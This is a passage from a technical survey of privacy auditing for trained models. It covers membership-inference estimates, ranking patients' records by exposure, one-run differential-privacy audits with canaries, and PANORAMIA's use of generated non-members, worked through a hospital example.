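The method also needs a test set that matches the training data, since unusually difficult test patients would put more non-members in the high-loss tail and raise the estimate even if the model leaked nothing. But the set can be fairly small, because true negatives are common enough to count. With 200 held-out patients and a TNR of 15%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

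Even with a perfect test set, the result is an estimate and not a bound. The hospital can't put the predicted TPR of 11.2% into ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR) and report that ε is at least 4.7, because nobody has run a test that achieved those rates on this model. The measured TNR is more promising. Differential privacy also limits how reliably a test can recognise non-members, so

TNR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ,

where FNR is the false negative rate. A TNR of 15% at an FNR of 0.1% would imply an ε of at least ln 150, or about 5.0, before allowing for sampling error. Like any rates counted in a single trained model, however, these don't give a valid bound on their own.

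### Predicting leakage from the weights alone

Another model-level predictor requires even less computation and uses no records. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) considered secure facilities where researchers train models on sensitive data. These facilities must check each model before releasing it, and may have many to check. Preen and Smith asked whether a model's weights, the parameters that connect one layer to the next, could predict its privacy leakage.

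One of their measures is the stable rank of a layer's weight matrix W:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of W) / (largest squared singular value of W).

The singular values describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A layer with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates. A layer with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4. Under the theory Preen and Smith draw on, a high stable rank means the weights still look fairly random and the model has spare capacity for memorising records.

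The researchers trained 44 simple neural networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset with 58,310 rows, and attacked each network with LiRA using 64 reference models. The rank correlation between stable rank and LiRA's AUC was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. The gap between training and test accuracy correlated less strongly with LiRA's AUC, at 0.68 and 0.54.

But stable rank did not predict how many members LiRA would identify at an FPR of 0.1%. Its correlation with LiRA's TPR was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Volkert, so on Volkert the models that looked safer by stable rank tended to be more exposed. The log α-norm, which combines the size of a layer's largest eigenvalues with how quickly they tail off, did better. Its correlations with the TPR were −0.55 on CIFAR-10 and about −0.40 on Volkert. Even combined with the accuracy gap, the log α-norm explained only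 19% of the variation in the logarithm of the TPR on CIFAR-10 and 16% on Volkert.

Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly reflects the size of the model, since larger matrices naturally have higher values. They tested only one simple type of network and did not check their fitted predictions on new models. For now, an auditor who has a matched test set should prefer the loss-based estimate.

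### Ranking records by their loss during training

A model can have a low final loss on a record because the record is easy or because the model memorised it. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, distinguish the two by looking at how the loss changed during training. The loss on an easy record falls within a few epochs (passes over the data), while the loss on a record the model has to memorise stays high for longer before it falls.

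The developer saves every member's loss after each epoch, which gives a loss trace. The score, called LT-IQR, is the interquartile range of that trace:

LT-IQR = (75th percentile of the record's losses) − (25th percentile).

Suppose training lasts 100 epochs. The infection patient's loss is above 2.0 for 25 epochs and below 0.1 for another 25, so the 75th and 25th percentiles are 2.0 and 0.1, and the score is the difference, 1.9. The hernia patient's loss drops almost at once, so the same percentiles are 0.05 and 0.02, and the score is 0.03. The scores differ even though both patients might finish with a loss of 0.02.

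To test the score, Pollock and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 reference models against a CIFAR-10 classifier. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 2,435 of the 25,000 members, which they defined as the vulnerable records. Of the 250 members with the highest LT-IQR, 92% were vulnerable, compared with 21% of the 250 with the highest final loss. However, a selection of 250 can include at most about a tenth of the vulnerable records. The top 2,500 by LT-IQR included 61% of them, but 40% of those selected were not vulnerable.

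On other architectures and datasets, between 79% and 97% of the top 1% were vulnerable. Over all members, LT-IQR had a rank correlation with LiRA's score of between 0.50 and 0.75, while the final loss never had one above 0.33. The exact formula seems to matter little, since a record's average loss over training worked almost as well as LT-IQR.

Saving the losses added no measurable time when the training run had already computed them, and about 20% when it needed an extra pass over the data. The method needs no reference models, and it needs no held-out records because it doesn't try to measure a false positive rate. It has no natural cut-off between safe and vulnerable patients. A hospital that saved no losses during training can't recover them from the finished model, and an outsider is unlikely to have them.

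The average LT-IQR may be unreliable as a model-level score. Pollock and colleagues suggest it might serve as one because it was highest on the dataset where LiRA did best. But in their own results for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the one with the highest average LT-IQR (0.64) had the lowest TPR under LiRA (5.4%). When Dodd and colleagues tested a model-level version of LT-IQR, its RMSE was 0.068, almost twice that of their own method.

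Differentially private training also makes the ranking less useful. When Pollock and colleagues added even modest noise during training, LiRA did little better than guessing, so there were almost no vulnerable records to find. When they limited each record's influence but added no noise, 37% of the records ranked in the top 5% were vulnerable under a loose limit and 15% under a tighter one, even though they had relaxed the FPR to 1%.

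### Ranking records by leverage

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) estimates how much a record's loss would rise if the developer removed the record from the training data. The method uses only the finished model and its training data, so it needs no loss traces.

In ordinary linear regression, they can calculate the rise exactly. Let e be the model's error on a patient. Let h be the patient's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the patient's own record pulls the model's prediction for that patient. Patients with unusual features have high leverage. Leaving the patient out changes the error from e to e/(1 − h), so the squared error rises by

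e² · (2h − h²) / (1 − h)².

Suppose the model is wrong by two days about both the infection patient and the hernia patient. The infection patient has a leverage of 0.5, so if the model were trained without that record, its error on that patient would be four days and the squared error would rise from 4 to 16. The hernia patient has a leverage of 0.01, so the same change would raise the squared error by only 0.08. The infection patient is therefore much more exposed, even though the current loss is the same for both.

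Deep networks have no exact formula, but their last layer is usually linear. Dorseuil and colleagues treat the rest of the network as fixed and apply an approximation to that layer. For a model that gives probability p to a yes-or-no outcome y, coded as 1 or 0, the score is

(y − p)² / (p(1 − p)) · h / (1 − h),

where the leverage h now takes into account how uncertain the model is about each record. A matrix version covers more than two outcomes.

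To establish the ground truth, they trained 200 reference models in each setting and measured how often LiRA correctly guessed each record's membership. They then checked what share of the most exposed 1% of records appeared in the top 5% by score, compared with the 5% that random selection would find.

| Data and model | Found by loss | Found by leverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, DINOv2 | 74% | 90% |
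| California house prices, neural network | 52% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 28% | 29% |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layer trained | 11% | 8% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 22% | 18% |

The leverage score improves on the plain loss mostly at the top of the ranking. Over all records, its rank correlation with LiRA's success ranged from 0.04 to 0.81, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.814, compared with 0.813 for the loss. Scoring every record took between three seconds and six minutes per model. A version that used the whole network took over two hours on CIFAR-10 instead of 30 seconds and found fewer of the exposed records.

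The failure on ImageNet-100 is worrying because LiRA was more successful there than on any other image dataset that Dorseuil and colleagues compared. They suggest that some of these models fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the remaining losses gave little indication of which records had been hard to learn. They also had to use a rougher approximation for the large last layer. Whatever the cause, a hospital shouldn't assume the score will work on a model that has memorised most of its patients' records.

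These results can't be compared directly with those for loss traces. Pollock and colleagues looked for the 10% of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA caught in one model, while Dorseuil and colleagues looked for the 1% most exposed across many models, a harder target. A developer who is about to train a model can save the loss traces and compute both scores.

Researchers disagree about what the hospital should do with the patients at the top of the list. Earlier research found that removing the most exposed records makes some of the remaining ones more exposed, an effect called the privacy onion. Pollock and colleagues still consider removal a practical defence because it lowers the model's overall risk. Dorseuil and colleagues reject removal and propose using the scores to choose canaries or to give individual records stronger protection during training. If the hospital does remove patients, it should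 retrain the model and rank everyone again, because the old list no longer shows who is most at risk.

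## Randomly including records in a single training run

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of training outcomes, so the most direct audit repeats the training. Suppose the hospital claims that its training code has an ε of 2. An auditor picks one patient and trains the model 1,000 times, flipping a coin before each run to decide whether to include that patient's record. After each run, the auditor examines the model and guesses whether it was trained on the record. Because the runs are independent, the auditor can use standard statistics to compute a lower bound on ε from the error counts.

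*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) calls this classic auditing and shows that the audit's bound approaches the true ε if the auditor picks the worst-case datasets and runs enough trials. But the discharge model takes about 19 minutes to train, so 1,000 runs would take 13 days on one GPU and would test only one patient. LiRA also trains many models, but it uses them to make better guesses, while a classic audit measures how often the guesses are wrong.

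A developer with a proof of ε still has reasons to run an audit. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a guarantee has failed or could fail, including a flawed proof for a well-known building block, rounding errors in computer arithmetic and careless handling of the random seed.

### One run and many coins

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs that test one record with one run that tests many. Their audit has five steps:

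1. The auditor chooses m canaries. All the other training records stay in the training data.
2. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary and includes the canary if the coin lands heads.
3. The developer trains the model once.
4. The auditor computes a membership score for every canary, whether or not it was in the training data, and sorts the scores.
5. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, abstains on the rest, and counts the correct guesses.

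Abstaining helps because most canaries affect the model too little for the auditor to guess reliably. Suppose the hospital uses 1,000 patients as canaries. If the auditor guesses on all of them and gets 600 right, the bound on ε is about 0.3. If the auditor guesses only on the 100 with the most extreme scores and gets 90 right, the bound is about 1.6. Guessing on fewer canaries usually raises the accuracy, but it also makes the result more subject to chance.

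Flipping a coin to decide whether to include each canary also prevents distribution shift between the included and excluded canaries, so no classifier can reliably tell them apart without using the model.

### Why one run can support a bound

Researchers had tested many records in one run before, but according to Steinke and colleagues, they had to assume that the guesses were independent. That assumption can fail because including one infection patient can change the model's score for another. The new proof relies instead on the independence of the coins.

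Suppose the auditor wants to guess one patient's coin and already knows how every other coin landed. Before the auditor sees the model, the odds that this patient was included are even. Only two training sets are possible, and they differ in one record. If the training code is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, any given model is at most e^ε times as likely to come from one of these sets as from the other. After seeing the model, the auditor can therefore have odds of at most e^ε to 1, and the guess is right with probability at most

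e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1, this is 73%. The limit is the same however the other coins landed, so it applies whether or not the auditor's other guesses were right. Over r guesses, the auditor can do no better than r independent coin flips that each come up "correct" with this probability:

Pr[v or more correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

When δ is above zero, the right-hand side gains an extra term of at most 2mδ, which is usually much smaller than that.

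The argument fails if the coin flips aren't independent. If one flip decided whether to include all 100 canaries, the two possible training sets would differ in 100 records. Training code with an ε of 0.1 could then shift the odds of which set was used by a factor of up to e^10. The auditor might guess all 100 correctly and report an ε far larger than the true one.

### What 100 guesses can show

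Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. At face value, 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1 and an ε of ln 9, or 2.2. To allow for luck, the auditor finds the success probability at which 90 or more correct guesses would happen only 5% of the time. It is 0.836, so with 95% confidence

ε ≥ ln(0.836 / 0.164) ≈ 1.6.

If all 100 guesses are right, the auditor solves p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.970 and a bound of about 3.5. No audit with 100 guesses can give a higher bound, even if the model has memorised every canary. At 90% accuracy, increasing the number of guesses from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound from 1.6 to 2.0.

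### Results against a known epsilon

Steinke and colleagues tested their audit on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training. At each step, DP-SGD limits how much any single record can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise. The size of the noise determines the ε that the developer can prove.

In their strongest test, the auditor could see the model after every step and insert artificial pushes, called gradients, in place of images. Each of the 5,000 canaries pushed on a single parameter that no other canary used. With δ = 0.00001, the results were:

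| Proven ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, auditing lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

The researchers also tried a more realistic test, in which the auditor could add only images and see only the final model. The canaries were test-set photographs with either correct or wrong labels. Using too few gave the auditor too little evidence, but the model couldn't memorise them all if there were too many. Mixing the canaries with ordinary training images weakened the audit considerably, which is a problem for real models, where canaries would be a small minority. According to Liu and Xiong, the best bound from earlier one-run audits with this level of access was about 1.3 for a proven ε of 4, obtained with 1,000 canaries.

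Even these bounds are slightly optimistic. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the confidence below 95%. Liu and colleagues asked which numbers had been tried and were told some values between 10 and 1,000. An auditor who wants a true 95% bound should fix the number of guesses in advance or choose it using a separate set of canaries.

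### Testing a whole trade-off curve

Part of the gap between the bounds and the proven ε comes from describing privacy with a single pair of numbers, ε and δ. Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with an example that involves no model. A program flips 100,000 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and publishes the results after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. This program has a μ of exactly 1, which corresponds to an ε of 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Their best audit guessed 1,510 coins and got 1,439 right, but its bound on ε was only 2.7.

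The observed accuracy of 95.3% is close to what the true μ of 1 predicts, since an auditor who picks the 1,510 most extreme values out of 100,000 should expect an accuracy of about 95%. Under the guess-counting bound, however, this result points to an ε below 4.38, because an ε of 4.38 would allow every guess to be 98.8% accurate. Gaussian noise very rarely produces outputs that revealing. The bound must also allow for unusual algorithms that concentrate their δ in rare failures that expose many records at once, which in this example multiplies the effect of δ by about 1,300.

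A more detailed guarantee, f-differential privacy, replaces ε and δ with a trade-off curve f between the two error rates. One example is Gaussian differential privacy, whose curve is set by a single parameter, μ. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) tests such curves directly. The auditor assumes the algorithm satisfies a particular curve, such as the one for μ = 0.8, and works out how many correct guesses it would allow. If the actual number is too high, the auditor rejects that curve and tries a weaker guarantee. The largest rejected μ is the lower bound, and the auditor can convert it to an ε.

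Their version of the game also arranges the canaries in groups of K. The developer trains on one randomly chosen canary from each group, and the auditor either guesses which one was chosen or abstains. With K = 2, half the canaries are in the training data, as in the original audit.

The resulting bound on ε depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A Gaussian shape is a natural choice for DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise, but a leak caused by a bug could have a different shape. Rejecting μ = 0.8 would still show that the algorithm violates that guarantee, but the ε converted from μ might be wrong.

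According to Xiang and colleagues, this analysis still leaves a gap even for plain Gaussian noise. They close it by accounting for how the auditor selects the guesses. The top 755 scores out of 100,000 are not typical draws, and their ranks help determine how accurate the guesses should be. Their method gave tight bounds for Gaussian noise, including when the algorithm used only a random sample of the records. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) had also reported tight results and caught a bug in a private algorithm, but Xiang and colleagues say its results are tight only when the guesses are independent.

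Better analysis can't make up for the auditor's poor guesses. Liu and colleagues compared the original audit with the one by Mahloujifar and colleagues on models whose inner workings the auditor couldn't see, and neither audit was consistently better.

### Interference between canaries

Keinan and colleagues prove that one-run audits can miss a leak even with unlimited canaries and the best possible guesses. They give three simple algorithms that offer no privacy (ε is infinite) but that an auditor can barely distinguish from harmless ones.

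The first publishes one randomly chosen record. This completely exposes one person but reveals almost nothing about the others, so an auditor who must make many guesses is right only about half the time. The second publishes the entire dataset with a probability of, say, 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing.

The third publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows every coin flip but one can work out the last with certainty, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against such a person. The auditor knows none of the flips, so the output doesn't help them guess any. This is an extreme case of interference, in which the effects of different canaries on the output mix.

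Ordinary training causes milder interference because each step adds up the effects of many records. If two infection patients have very similar records, training on either one lowers the loss on both, and the auditor can't easily tell which was in the training data. A one-run bound can therefore be valid but far below the true ε.

The artificial gradients of Steinke and colleagues avoid interference by giving each canary its own parameter. Keinan and colleagues found that the audit gives a tighter bound when a few canaries share each parameter. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, an ε of 2 and 100 guesses by the auditor. The average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight, because the auditor could pick the clearest cases from more canaries.

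They also propose telling the auditor the result of each coin flip after the auditor guesses it. The bound remains valid because the limit on each guess holds even for someone who knows the results of the other flips. In a simpler simulation, the ordinary bound fell once there were more than five canaries per parameter, but the bound from this adaptive audit kept rising.

### Better scores and invented canaries

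The original audit ranks canaries by a score that ignores how difficult each one is. Liu and colleagues instead used quantile regression to compare each canary's score with the scores of similar non-members. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and examined only the final models. With 47,500 training images, 2,500 of them canaries, the average bound rose from 0.21 to 0.25. With 20,000 training images, all of them canaries, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. For each run, the researchers used the better of two audit methods, which makes all four figures slightly too high. The improvement depends on having extra held-out images to fit the regressor.

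Liu and Xiong reduce interference by creating canaries that have as little as possible in common. In their UniAud audit, each canary is random noise with a random label, and the developer trains on all of them. The auditor then draws a second random label for each canary, which takes the place of a left-out canary, and uses the model's loss on each label to guess which of the two it was trained on.

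With 2,000 canaries and a proven ε of 8, UniAud's bound was 3.1, compared with 1.2 for mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the choice of model. UniAud's bound was 3.1 with a very wide two-layer network trained only on canaries, but 1.3 with the same kind of image network used for the mislabeled photographs.

At a proven ε of 1, the wide network gave a bound of 1.09, which should not have exceeded 1. This may be chance, since a 95% bound can be wrong one time in 20. It may also be because UniAud's test swaps one record for another, whereas DP-SGD's guarantee usually concerns adding or removing a record. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so it can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. An auditor should check that the developer's claim and the test use the same definition.

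A model trained only on noise is useless for anything else, so this version of UniAud tests the training code. A second version, UniAud++, stamps a small random patch on some real images and trains the model to predict a random tag for each patch alongside its normal task. Every real image stays in the training data. One network trained this way was more accurate than one audited with ordinary images, because the ordinary audit had removed about half of its canaries from training. But UniAud++ measures how well the model memorised the tags, which may be a poor measure of how well it memorised the images.

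### Designing canaries that do not interfere

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, make canaries by optimising real images. They first select images that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. They then adjust the pixels to make each canary easier to detect, with a penalty for canaries that the model represents in similar ways. In one test, strengthening this penalty cut interference about tenfold and raised the share of included canaries that the audit detected from 11% to 31%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

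The table compares four kinds of canary on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 canaries and access only to the final model. The bounds on ε come from models trained with DP-SGD and use the analysis of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

| Canaries | TPR at 5% FPR, no protection | Bound when proven ε is 10 | Bound when proven ε is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mislabeled images | 22% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
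| Earlier optimised canaries | 15% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| New optimised canaries | 31% | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The new canaries took 1.2 hours to create, compared with 96 to 120 hours for the earlier ones. But on models trained with DP-SGD, the two kinds performed about equally well. At a proven ε of 4 or less, every average bound was below 0.4, and the results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. The best average bound at each of these levels was only about a tenth to a sixth of the proven ε.

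Repeated training remains the more powerful method. Dagréou and colleagues also audited an unprotected model using a single optimised canary and 1,288 training runs. They detected the canary 72% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, but this took 170 GPU-hours, compared with 1.3 for the one-run audit. The 72% is only roughly comparable with the one-run audit's 31%, because the first is a rate across runs for one canary and the second is a rate across canaries in one run.

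### What the coins cost

A one-run audit needs no reference models or separate set of non-members. A coin flip decides whether each canary is included in training, and the excluded canaries serve as the non-members. If the canaries are real patients' records, however, the model can't learn from the excluded ones. A hospital that uses 1,000 of its 10,000 patient records as canaries loses about 500 training records.

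An unfair coin could reduce the amount of data lost. Steinke and colleagues prove a version of their bound for such coins but doubt that it would be useful, because the signal should be harder to detect. It may still be useful when the test is good at recognising non-members. Suppose the auditor makes only "out" guesses, and the test flags 20% of the left-out patients and 2% of the included ones. With 1,000 canaries and a fair coin, about 100 of 110 guesses are right, and the bound is about 1.7. If each canary instead has a 90% chance of inclusion, only about 20 of 38 guesses are right. But the prior odds that a patient was left out are now only 1 to 9, so even this accuracy is strong evidence of leakage, and the bound is again about 1.7. The hospital would leave about 100 patients out of training instead of 500.

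Using invented canaries avoids the loss of real records, although training on them may make the model slightly less accurate. They work well for checking a claim of differential privacy, because such a claim covers every possible record, including strange ones. They are much less informative about the hospital's actual patients. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the audit detected 31% of the optimised canaries but did no better than guessing on randomly chosen images. A hospital that used only optimised canaries would probably overestimate the exposure of its typical patients.

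Whichever canaries the auditor uses, someone must flip the coins before training and make sure the developer follows the results. Cebere and colleagues identify this random assignment as the key assumption behind both classic and one-run audits. An outsider can supply the canaries and keep the coin flips secret, but only if the developer cooperates. If the hospital has already trained its model on every patient, it can't audit that model this way.

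## Using generated records as non-members

A hospital with no real non-members left can generate artificial ones. PANORAMIA (Kazmi et al., NeurIPS 2024) trains a generator to imitate the hospital's patients and uses the artificial patients as non-members. It seems to be the first complete attempt to audit a finished model without retraining or reserved data. The auditor needs some known members, though not the whole training set, and the target model's loss on any record they choose.

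### A generator and two classifiers

The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor splits the known members into two sets, one for training the generator and one for the audit. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Kazmi and colleagues gave the generator 10,000 of the target's 50,000 training images.
2. The auditor trains the generator and uses it to produce artificial records.
3. The auditor trains an attack, a classifier that tells members from generated records. Its inputs are the record and the target model's loss on it.
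4. The auditor trains a second classifier, called the baseline, to do the same job without the target model.
5. The auditor pairs new members with new generated records and flips a coin for each pair to decide which of the two to test. For each classifier, the auditor takes the records with the highest scores, guesses that they are members, and counts the correct guesses.

Training is already over, so the coins decide only which records appear in the test, unlike in a one-run audit. The attack can succeed by detecting leakage from the target or flaws in the generated records, which are a form of distribution shift. The baseline, a blind classifier, can use only the flaws, so its success indicates how much of the attack's success those flaws might explain.

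This comparison is unfair to the baseline because the target's loss helps the attack spot fakes even if the target leaks nothing. Any competent image model will have a high loss on a garbled picture. Kazmi and colleagues therefore gave the baseline the loss of a helper model trained on generated records to do the same task as the target.

PANORAMIA does need some extra training for the helper, although far less than LiRA needs. In the GPT-2 experiments, training the target took about 13 hours on four GPUs. On the same hardware, training the helper took about four hours, and training and running the generator took another two and a half.

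### Measuring the generator's flaws

Kazmi and colleagues describe the generator's quality with a single number, c. Let P_D(x) be the probability of drawing record x from the real population and P_G(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The generator is c-close if, for every possible record x,

P_G(x) ≥ e^(−c) · P_D(x).

A smaller c means a better generator. If one real patient in 1,000 has the unusual infection but only one artificial patient in 10,000 does, some infection records must be at least ten times rarer among the artificial patients, so c is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Every generator that can produce all possible records is c-close for some c, but that c may be too large to be useful. For a generator that fills a CIFAR-sized image with random pixels, the definition guarantees only that c is at most about 17,000.

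The condition requires the generator to produce realistic records often enough, but doesn't limit how often it produces bad ones. Bad records do no harm because the audit counts only guesses of "member", so an auditor gains nothing by recognising an obvious fake.

The two tests follow from the odds. Before the auditor looks at a record, the coin makes it equally likely to be real or generated. The record's contents can multiply the odds that it is real by at most e^c. The baseline's guesses are therefore right with probability at most

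e^c / (1 + e^c).

If the target's training was ε-differentially private, the target's behaviour can multiply the odds by at most another e^ε. The limit for the attack is then

e^(c+ε) / (1 + e^(c+ε)).

As in a one-run audit, the auditor can then compare the number of correct guesses with the number of successes in independent coin flips that have this probability of success.

Suppose the hospital's auditor makes 500 guesses with each classifier, a number fixed in advance. The baseline gets 440 right, or 88%, and the attack gets 480 right, or 96%. If the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally between the two tests, a simple correction for chance subtracts √(ln 40 / 1,000), or 6.1 percentage points, from each accuracy. The baseline's corrected accuracy of 81.9% implies that c is at least ln(0.819/0.181), or 1.5. The attack's corrected accuracy of 89.9% implies that c + ε is at least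 2.2. PANORAMIA reports the difference, about 0.7, as its estimate of ε.

Kazmi and colleagues use a tighter correction and try every possible number of guesses, keeping the best result for each classifier. They account for this selection by dividing the error allowance by the number of options tried.

### Why the difference is not a lower bound

One target was ResNet101, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The baseline gave a lower bound of 2.44 on c, which corresponds to being right about 92% of the time when it guesses "member". The attack gave a lower bound of 3.60 on c + ε, or about 97%, which is 1.16 higher than the baseline's bound. The same attack with real non-members gave a bound of 1.22 on ε, and a one-run audit gave 1.41.

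The 1.16 looks like a slightly cautious lower bound, but it isn't a lower bound at all. The attack's result does prove that

ε ≥ 3.60 − c.

To put a lower bound on ε, the auditor needs an upper bound on c, but the baseline gives only a lower bound of 2.44. If c is 3.0, the evidence supports an ε of at least 0.60. If c is 3.60 or more, the generator's flaws could explain all of the attack's success, even if the target leaks nothing.

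Kazmi and colleagues call this a major limitation. In their conference slides, they claim only that the target is no more private than the estimate if the generator is as good as the baseline suggests. They hope someone will find a way to measure or enforce an upper limit on c, which would make the bound valid.

The reported leakage therefore depends on how much effort the auditor puts into the baseline. Without the helper model, the baseline's bound on c for CIFAR-10 was only 1.25. Subtracting that from 3.60 would have given 2.35, twice the published estimate, for the same target and attack. Neglecting the baseline in PANORAMIA increases the reported leakage, whereas putting less effort into an ordinary audit produces a smaller bound.

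### Results on images and text

The table shows six of the targets. "Difference" is PANORAMIA's estimate of ε, and the last two columns come from audits that used real non-members. The one-run audit used ordinary records rather than specially made canaries.

| Target and training epochs | Bound on c | Bound on c + ε | Difference | Same attack, real non-members | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
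| ResNet101, CIFAR-10, 20 | 2.44 | 2.76 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| ResNet101, CIFAR-10, 100 | 2.44 | 3.60 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, 300 | 2.44 | 5.98 | 3.54 | 3.65 | 3.73 |
| Small network, CelebA faces, 100 | 2.05 | 3.38 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text, 37 | 3.62 | 3.85 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text, 150 | 3.62 | 6.02 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

On images, PANORAMIA's estimates were always slightly below the results with real non-members. They also rose with the number of epochs, as they should, because longer training made the models memorise more.

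On text, PANORAMIA's estimates were much too low. For GPT-2 after 37 epochs, it estimated 0.22 ± 0.37, and Kazmi and colleagues don't claim to have detected a leak. The one-run audit's bound for the same model was 2.82. After 150 epochs, PANORAMIA estimated 2.40, compared with 5.73 from the one-run audit. Using real non-members would have closed only 1.20 of that gap. Much of the rest probably exists because the one-run audit also counts correct guesses of "non-member", which PANORAMIA cannot use.

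The generator's flaws also limit how much leakage PANORAMIA can detect. With about 5,000 members in the test, even a perfect attack could demonstrate a c + ε of only about 6, after correcting for trying many numbers of guesses. The baseline's bound on c was 3.62, so the difference between the two could be at most about 2.4. Doubling the test to 20,000 records raised the estimate only to about 2.59.

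Adding records helped more on images. PANORAMIA can use any known member and generate as many non-members as it needs, whereas the one-run audit was limited by the number of test images. For ResNet101 after 100 epochs, PANORAMIA's estimate eventually reached 2.62, while the one-run audit reached at most 2.23. With few records, the one-run audit gave the higher figure. The true ε can be well above a one-run bound, so 2.62 isn't necessarily too high, but no audit with real non-members confirmed it.

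### Models with a privacy guarantee

Kazmi and colleagues also tested ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. For models with a proven ε of 15 and 10, PANORAMIA's estimates were 1.13 and 0.26, close to the one-run bounds of 1.20 and 0.28. At a proven ε of 1 or 2, PANORAMIA detected no leakage and the one-run audit detected almost none. Neither method detected leakage from GPT-2 models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, even at a proven ε of 10.

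The proven ε was a poor guide to the measured leakage. Two ResNet18 models trained with different settings both had a proven ε of 15, but PANORAMIA estimated 1.13 for one and 0 for the other. Kazmi and colleagues suspect that overfitting matters more. Only the model with the higher estimate was more accurate on its training images than on new ones.

At a proven ε of 1, the attack's bound was 1.41, far below the baseline's 2.44. The attack has the record and the target's loss, but the baseline has the helper's loss, which is apparently better for distinguishing generated records from real ones than the loss of a very private target. The attack's 1.41 is close to the 1.25 that the baseline achieved without a helper. A target of this kind might therefore have to leak quite a lot before the attack overtook the baseline and PANORAMIA reported any leakage.

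### Rare patients are the hardest to imitate

PANORAMIA's results were inconclusive on tabular data, the kind the hospital has. Kazmi and colleagues trained small networks on Adult, a standard census dataset. PANORAMIA's estimates were 0 and 0.06, with an uncertainty of about 0.15, while the one-run audit gave bounds of about 0.65 for the same networks.

The cause was a small number of people with extreme values, such as very large capital gains. The generator rarely produced such values, so the baseline could confidently label their records as real. This raised the bound on c, so the attack could add little. The results also varied widely with how many of these people were in the test.

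The hospital's infection patient is a similar case. Models often memorise unusual records, which generators are also most likely to miss. PANORAMIA can therefore have the most trouble measuring leakage for the patients who are most exposed. A small dataset makes this worse because the generator needs its own share of the known members, which was half in the text experiments. The dementia clinic would have to train a generator to imitate the records of its rarest patients using only about 1,000 records.

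### Whether the baseline was strong enough

Kazmi and colleagues had three reasons to trust their baseline. The helper model made it stronger, the baseline's bound levelled off with more training data, and PANORAMIA's estimates stayed below the results with real non-members in tests of the same size.

Two years later, Cebere and colleagues tried to reuse PANORAMIA's approach to generating CIFAR-10 images. They used a public image model unrelated to the target to convert real and generated images into lists of numbers, called features. They then trained several kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart from the features alone, with AUCs ranging from about 0.915 to 0.975. The generated images looked realistic to people, but statistically they barely overlapped with the real ones.

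The new classifiers may have been much better than the baseline at telling real images from generated ones, which is the problem the baseline was meant to guard against. If their scores for real and generated images followed two equally wide bell curves, a classifier with an AUC of 0.915, the lowest in the range, could pick out a quarter of the real images at a false positive rate of about 0.45%. About 98% of its guesses would be right, and c would be at least 4.0, before allowing for sampling error. That is more than the 3.60 that the attack on ResNet101 demonstrated for c and ε together. The bell curves are an assumption, and Cebere and colleagues didn't calculate c for these images, but the example shows that a better baseline could erase the whole estimate of 1.16.

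The levelling-off is weak evidence against this. It shows that more data would not have helped that classifier much, but one with better features could still have done better.

The agreement with the results from real non-members is stronger evidence. It shows that ResNet101 leaked and that 1.16 was a reasonable estimate of what the same attack could prove with them. But this comparison requires real non-members, and an auditor who has them doesn't need PANORAMIA. For a new model and generator, the auditor has to assume that the baseline found nearly all of the generator's flaws.

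### A better image generator

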